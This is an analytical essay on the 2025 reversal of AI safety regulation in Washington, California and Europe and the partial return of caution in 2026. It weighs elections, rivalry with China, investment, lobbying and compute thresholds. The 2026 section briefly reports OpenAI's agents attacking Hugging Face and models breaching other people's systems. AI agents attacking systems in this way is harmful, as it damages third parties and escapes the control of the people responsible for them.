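Supporters of the reversal argued that regulation also harms people nobody can identify, such as patients who die because a medicine arrives five years late and people who would have worked at a business that never opened. In Paris, Vance described AI as a new industrial revolution that "will never come to pass if overregulation deters innovators" (VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*). Richards (2025), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift."

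R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* calls the principle "permissionless innovation." People may try new things unless someone shows that those things cause serious harm, whereas under the precautionary principle developers must first show that their products are safe. Officials can't foresee most uses of a general-purpose technology, so supporters would rather correct mistakes as they appear than guess at them in advance. Vance also warned officials to consider whether safety rules requested by large established companies would benefit the public or the companies.

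Vance did not dismiss safety entirely. In a sympathetic account, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, Hodges (2025) quotes him as denying that "all concerns about safety go out the window."

The argument for permissionless innovation is persuasive for most uses of AI, where people can notice and correct harm, but it is much weaker for irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic. In their August 2023 essay, Bremmer and Suleyman argued for precaution because governments could not repair the worst outcomes afterward. Both sides could accept permissionless innovation for a shopping assistant, but they disagree about how many AI systems could cause irreversible harm, and how soon.

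### A new president

The change of government best explains the reversal in Washington. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order, which they said imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Trump repealed it a week before DeepSeek's model shook the markets.

The American election was only part of the cause. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed the state's stricter safety bill five weeks before the vote. Abroad, Britain's Labour government kept postponing the law on powerful models that it had promised in 2024, and the European Commission also pulled back, though it does not answer to American voters.

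Biden's rules were also easy to reverse because they relied on an executive order, which Trump could revoke with a signature. But Trump needed Congress to override state laws, and almost every senator in his own party refused. States could therefore still pass new laws in the same year as the federal reversals.

### Rivalry with China

In August 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that the United States and China both saw AI as "a zero-sum game" and would regard a pause as "foolish unilateral disarmament." They added that "few powerful constituencies favor containing AI." In 2025, officials in Trump's administration described the race in much the same way, but as a reason for pride.

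The rivalry between the United States and China can't by itself explain why policy changed in 2025. According to the essay, both powers already held this view of their rivalry in 2023, when Biden was about to issue his safety order. A government driven mainly by fear of China would also have tightened its chip controls, but Trump reopened sales of one Nvidia chip in July 2025 and approved a more powerful one in December.

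Rivalry with China probably did more to justify the reversal than to start it. Opponents of any rule could argue that China would not follow it, and DeepSeek's R1 model made that argument much more convincing by suggesting that the American lead was small.

### Growth and lobbying

Hopes for growth better explain Europe's change. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and that its rules were holding back technology companies. On his first full day in office, Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a data center project whose backers promised up to $500 billion. Later, at the Paris summit, President Macron announced €109 billion in planned AI investment in France, and the Commission said it would mobilize €200 billion across the EU.

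Governments competing for large AI investments have a clear reason to promise lighter rules. But this does not easily explain why California passed Senate Bill 53 when it has more AI companies to lose than any other state. It also does not easily explain why governments became more worried in 2026 while investment kept growing.

Companies lobbied for lighter rules in both Europe and the United States, but lobbying seems to have affected the strictness and timing of laws more than the overall outcome. California and New York both settled for less than their legislatures had first passed, and European companies got much of the delay they had requested. However, several of the largest companies badly wanted a ban on enforcing state laws, and it was defeated by 99 votes to 1. The industry was also divided, since Anthropic opposed the ban and backed SB 53.

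### No visible disaster

By early 2025, AI had caused none of the catastrophes experts had warned about two years earlier. Politicians find it hard to justify measures to prevent something nobody has seen, so it makes sense that their interest faded.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 were enough to worry governments in 2023, even without a disaster, and legislators in California and New York acted in 2025 without waiting for one. Governments seem to respond to striking demonstrations of what AI can do, as well as to harm. Their response depends on whose model it is. GPT-4 made many politicians want guardrails, whereas a Chinese model made many want to build faster.

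### Weaknesses in the 2023 proposals

Some of the 2023 proposals were too vague to withstand scrutiny. The open letter that March called for a six-month pause without specifying who would verify it, and Suleyman wanted licenses for the most sophisticated systems but did not set a threshold.

Even the precise proposals had a problem, because R1, the model that most alarmed Washington in 2025, would have fallen below the main compute thresholds governments had set. V3, the model underlying R1, used about 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of Biden's.

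Poor design probably did not cause the reversal, because narrow measures did not consistently fare better than broad ones. They roughly did in California, where Newsom vetoed a broad bill and signed a narrower one. But Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty even though it placed little burden on developers, and the EU's modest liability proposal failed while its heavier duties for frontier developers took effect on schedule in August 2025.

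The election therefore explains most of the American federal reversal, and hopes for economic growth explain much of the European one. Lobbying and design help explain why the state laws were modest, but not why the federal government turned against them.

### The partial return of 2026

The causes of the 2025 turn were still present in the summer of 2026. Trump was still president, China was still close behind, and companies were investing and lobbying more than ever. These causes therefore can't explain why officials became more cautious. The main change was in what AI systems could do and had begun to do.

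The White House acted on hacking first, when Trump ordered voluntary model reviews on June 2. Cameron (2026) described the change in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order came a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so that attack can't have prompted it. The order's focus on cyberattacks supports Suleyman's view in 2023 that security officials would respond to threats from hostile groups sooner than to talk of superintelligence.

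Companies became more cautious after the attack. In September Suleyman told Herrera that the industry had reached an inflection point, because models could now write flawless code and breach other people's systems. He dismissed an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI had a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity as "not really a helpful frame," but agreed that people were "genuinely concerned about the pace of progress."

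Trump disagreed. That same month, during a visit to his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he called doomsday scenarios exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them. He also said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026) and that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributed Trump's refusal largely to competition with China and thought major safety legislation unlikely before a major incident.

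About two weeks later, Trump hosted the signing of the voluntary White House accord. Basu interpreted the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the year's safety failures. Vance said at the time that the administration still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

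In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that included Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump had sounded confident in public in September, but *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group had to reconcile fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet.

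By early December the administration had tightened Chinese companies' access to rented chips and agreed with Beijing to exchange warnings about AI incidents. Bremmer and Suleyman had expected that the threat of uncontrolled AI might eventually give the two rivals a reason to cooperate. At home, the White House still relied on voluntary testing and the accord, and does not appear to have asked Congress for the power to stop a dangerous model.

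Britain moved further, at least in its public position. None of the main measures that governments gave up or delayed in 2025 had returned in its old form:

| Lost or delayed in 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Biden's duty to report very large training runs | No federal equivalent; developers can volunteer models for testing |
| Biden's worldwide licensing of advanced chips | Officials formally repealed most of it and wrote narrower rules aimed at China |
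| The EU's AI liability proposal | No apparent replacement, but a separate 2024 law on defective products covers software from December 9 |
| The EU's August 2026 start for rules on high-risk uses | Lawmakers moved it to December 2027 |

Most of what the White House added in 2026 is as easy to undo as Biden's order was. A president can revoke the June order or dissolve the task force with a signature, and the companies can leave the accord at any time.
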